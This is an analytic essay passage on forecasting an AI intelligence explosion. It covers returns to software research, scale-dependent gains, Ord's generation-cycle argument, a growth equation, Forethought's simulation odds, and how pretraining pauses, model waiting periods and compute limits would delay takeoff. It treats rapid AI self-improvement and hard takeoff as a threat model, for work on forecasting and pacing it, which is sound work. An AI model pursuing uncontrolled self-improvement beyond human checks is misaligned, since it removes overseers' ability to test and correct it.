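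Some software improvements, like the transformer, help more as training runs grow. If half of past progress depended on growing runs, the same effort on fixed hardware would produce half as many doublings, and *r* would halve. The table shows what happens if *r* falls from 1.5 to 0.75, with *p* at 0.3 and the first doubling taking 30 days in both cases.

| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
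| First doubling | 30 days | 30 days |
| Eleventh doubling | 15 days | 60 days |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 224 days | 418 days |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 336 days | 1,254 days |

The second thousandfold gain takes half as long as the first with the higher *r* and twice as long with the lower *r*. The real difference would probably be larger, because the first doubling would take longer too. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks this effect could very plausibly prevent an explosion. He counts it as a shortage of computing power rather than data, because it follows from keeping the hardware fixed.

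Forethought's central estimate of *r* is 1.2, just above the threshold. The estimate starts at 1.4 because training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. It rises to 4 because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and because models also improve after pretraining. It then falls to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because some gains depend on scale, and to 1.2 to allow for the easy improvements that people will have found before AI takes over the research. These adjustments to the initial 1.4 are largely judgement, and the full range, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes both acceleration and slowdown.

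The discount for scale, which lowers *r* from 3 to 1.7, may be too small. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 to changes that depend on scale. Reducing *r* by 88% would leave it at about 0.4. However, most of those gains came from a single invention, the transformer, and better data seems to have contributed more since.

### Slower steps that still accelerate

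A limit can make an explosion take longer without stopping it from accelerating. In Davidson's example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then one month to reach superintelligence. If a bottleneck makes both steps take 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months. The second step still takes a quarter as long as the first, so *r* hasn't changed.

A limit that tightens as capability rises lowers *r*. If the limit lengthened the first step from four months to six and the second from one month to six, progress would no longer accelerate.

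A fixed wait, by contrast, can be a small part of the early steps and most of the later ones, once everything else is fast. If every step needs an extra month for testing, a four-month step takes five months and a one-month step takes two. A later step that would have taken a week takes more than five weeks, most of it spent waiting.

The table applies this to the limits on self-improvement during a software intelligence explosion.

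| Limit | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that need new observations | Tightens where they matter | More thinking can't increase the supply, but AI research needs few of them |
| Few bits per graded attempt | Constant, or tightens | Cheaper attempts help, but harder tasks need longer attempts |
| Unreliable checking | Tightens | Better work is harder to judge, except where a machine can check it |
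| Poor sample efficiency | Eases | Better learning algorithms reduce the need for data |
| Human-quality ceiling and paradigm tax | Roughly constant | Every new system lacks human examples to learn from |
| Experiments on cells, patients or markets | Fixed wait | Some processes take a minimum time, though few of them matter for AI research |
| Memory bandwidth | Roughly constant | Slow decoding affects each generation, though better software helps |
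| Software ceiling | Tightens | Improvements run out, but probably only after many orders of magnitude |
| Chips for experiments | Lowers *r*, and may tighten | In the CES function, extra labour counts for less and less if ρ is below 0 |

Davidson argues that AI loses the help of human examples only once, when it passes the human-quality ceiling set by the best human work. No later step can use such examples, so the loss makes each one harder by about the same amount. He also considers that data may get gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. In that case, the difficulty is already slowing progress, and passing the ceiling would ease it somewhat and raise *r*.

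This argument accounts for the loss of human examples but not for the difficulty of judging what replaces them. A company may be able to tell whether an AI's research plan is slightly better than its best scientist's, but not which of two far better plans to prefer. If new training data depend on such judgements, the limit could become tighter with each improvement in the AI.

### The time each cycle takes

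With *r* fixed at 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 448 days. Forecasters take such results to mean that something outside the model must stop the growth before it becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord argues that the infinity depends on an unrealistic simplification. The formula treats improvement as continuous, but a new AI system can help with research only once it exists.

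Ord instead models a series of cycles, where cycle *n* has a generation time of *T*ₙ and ends with a capability of *A*ₙ. He shows that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite and *A*ₙ grows without limit. When both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles finish by a finite date, and together they take capability past every finite level. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date, so capability is still finite at that date.

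The generation time therefore has to approach zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so capability doesn't reach infinity at any finite date, even if each cycle multiplies it by an enormous and growing factor. If the generation times shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/*n*^1.01, capability reaches infinity at a finite date even if each cycle adds only 1/*n* to it.

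Growth can be faster than exponential even if every cycle takes the same time. Suppose each cycle takes a month and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in four months. A continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity after half a month, while the monthly version always stays finite. Ord's result therefore makes infinite growth much less likely, but gives little reason to worry less about a hard takeoff.

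Doubling times can't substitute for generation times, because a cycle that quadruples capability in two months has the same doubling time as one that doubles it in one month. Doubling times can even fall to zero while the generation time stays the same, if each cycle adds enough capability.

Training runs, experiments that depend on earlier results, and reinforcement learning on month-long projects all limit how short a generation can be. A company may also want to test a new model before trusting it with research, and some tests involve watching it work for a while. Cycles that involve improving hardware are slower still, and Ord estimates that replacing EUV lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips, would take decades.

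Other cycles take only seconds, such as a model rewriting its scaffold (the surrounding software that gives it instructions and tools). Ord expects these cycles to run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself also changes.

Developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Forethought tried a version of its simulation in which training gets faster in step with research. If the pace of progress would otherwise double after five software doublings, in this version it doubles after six, because the extra one goes into shortening training runs. This hardly changed the results. But this version assumes that training can keep getting shorter, which may be wrong as training time approaches a minimum.

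Ord thinks a floor on cycle time could plausibly divide an intelligence explosion into phases. Progress would start out exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the cycles, settle into a much faster exponential when they couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off. Even without the acceleration, AI that made research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year.

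### Data and computing power in one equation

Few models of self-improvement include data as a separate input. An exception is the growth equation proposed by Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*:

Δ*I* ≈ *C*^α × *D*^β × *η*^γ

Δ*I* is the gain in capability, *C* is computing power, *D* is data and *η* is algorithmic efficiency. The exponents measure how strongly each input affects the gain. If capability grows at a rate of at least *a* × *I*^*q*, with *q* above 1, it reaches infinity within a time of

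*I*(0)^(1 − *q*) / (*a*(*q* − 1))

For example, if capability starts at 1, *a* is 0.5 per year and *q* is 1.5, this happens within four years.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that infinite growth requires the exponents for computing power (α) and efficiency (γ) to add up to more than 1. The exponent for data, β, isn't in this condition, which makes sense if computing power and efficiency rise in proportion to capability but data does not. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.4, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.8. If computing power and efficiency both rise in proportion to capability, the total is 1.2, which is above the threshold. If chips are fixed, the total is 0.8, but it rises to 1.1 if the AI can also gather data in proportion to its capability. In this example, the supply of new information determines whether growth on fixed chips can become infinite.

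The equation multiplies its inputs together, so enough computing power can make up for almost any shortage of data, much as labour can replace chips in the CES function when ρ is 0. This is reasonable when the data already contain the answer, but no amount of computing can recover information that the data lack, such as the code to a safe. The framework's continuous version also assumes smooth change and has no minimum generation time, so it can produce infinities that Ord's cycles would not. Jafari and colleagues add caps based on power, memory and bandwidth. A cap on the growth rate rules out infinite growth, but it could be high enough to permit a hard takeoff.

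The framework's measure of capability causes another problem. It tracks, on a logarithmic scale, how close an AI's errors on a set of tests have come to the lowest level possible. An AI that made no avoidable errors would have a finite score, so capability on this scale can't become infinite if the estimates of the lowest possible errors are right. The framework avoids this problem with a second definition of a singularity, in which the growth rate becomes infinite at a finite level of capability.

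Jafari and colleagues want AI companies to watch how steeply the growth rate rises with capability, and to treat a slope above 1 on a logarithmic graph as a warning. They say rescaling the individual test scores doesn't change the slope, but Ord's discussion of chess suggests it can. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating, which gives a slope of 0. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which gives a slope of 1. Ord also points out that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out infinite growth, because they may change later, and this applies to estimates of *r* as well.

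### How much progress might fit into a year

Forethought's simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's chips stay the same, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or understand the results. The simulation also assumes ρ = 0, so more labour can always speed up research. It runs many times with values drawn from these ranges:

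| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room left for software to improve, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A year of recent AI progress means roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute, half of it (on a logarithmic scale) from software and half from chips. In the simulation all of it has to come from software. The results are:

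| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| More than 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The 60% figure depends less on *r* than one might expect. At the middle estimate, software progress immediately becomes eight times faster. Even with no further acceleration, a year at that pace brings eight years of software progress, which equals four years of overall progress. Ten years of overall progress in one year would take a steady 20-fold software speedup. Such a large gain is much more likely if progress also accelerates and the software ceiling is far away.

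The initial speedup is therefore a crucial assumption, but there is little evidence for it. Five AI researchers' guesses imply a speedup of about 10-fold when they were asked for the total, and about 28-fold when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic formula gives 15-fold. Forethought chose a lower central estimate, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

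The simulation assumes that *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling, which is also a guess. Returns might instead stay high until near the ceiling, or drop much earlier because further improvements need experiments too large for the available chips. Another version of the simulation lets AI speed up research gradually before full automation. This raises the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year to 32%, probably because that version starts with a higher *r* and more room to improve.

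Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress at the recent rate, might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. Whether three years of progress in four months would be a hard takeoff depends on how far above human level "far superhuman" is. Ten years of progress in four months probably would be, and Forethought gives progress that fast about a 10% chance.

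### A six-week delay

AI may already have begun to speed up its own development. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took this into account in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

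Later that month, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January, as *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported. The delay is an unusual test case for such forecasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

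Pretraining matters much less in the AI Futures Project's model. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Each day without pretraining therefore sets progress back by less than two hours.

Anthropic did not stop its other research, which probably explains the small effect. Its researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they have, and the delayed training run can then use those improvements. In this model, the start date of one pretraining run hardly limits progress. Pretraining still matters, however. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been improving at an accelerating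 pace for about a year. They think a limit on pretraining loss would help slow AI down, but less than other measures would.

A wait that applies to every new model has more effect. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

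When cycles overlap, a long wait before each model's release slows an explosion less than its length suggests, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Ten new models would mean 600 days of waiting if each cycle had to finish before the next could begin, but with overlap the delay is much shorter. Ord describes a similar equation, in which today's progress depends on the capability AI had some time ago. A fixed lag rules out infinite growth but still allows growth faster than exponential.

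Taking chips away from research has a much larger effect in the group's forecasts. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Their example company currently uses 64%. This fits the view that experiments limit progress more than the timing of any single training run does. But the estimates all come from one group's modelling, so they follow from its assumptions and don't independently confirm them.

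One of those assumptions concerns feedback. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the model that divides research judgement into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results carry over to large models, which a company can check by training the large model. The other is choosing measures that reflect what people really want from the AI, which is much harder to check because checking it requires tests in real use. In this variant, AI surpasses top experts at nearly all white-collar work in June 2027 if it improves equally fast at both skills, and in February 2029 if it improves at the hard-to-check skill only a sixth as fast. The slower rate is an assumption, but it delays the forecast by 20 months, longer than the cut of two-thirds or more in research computing would.
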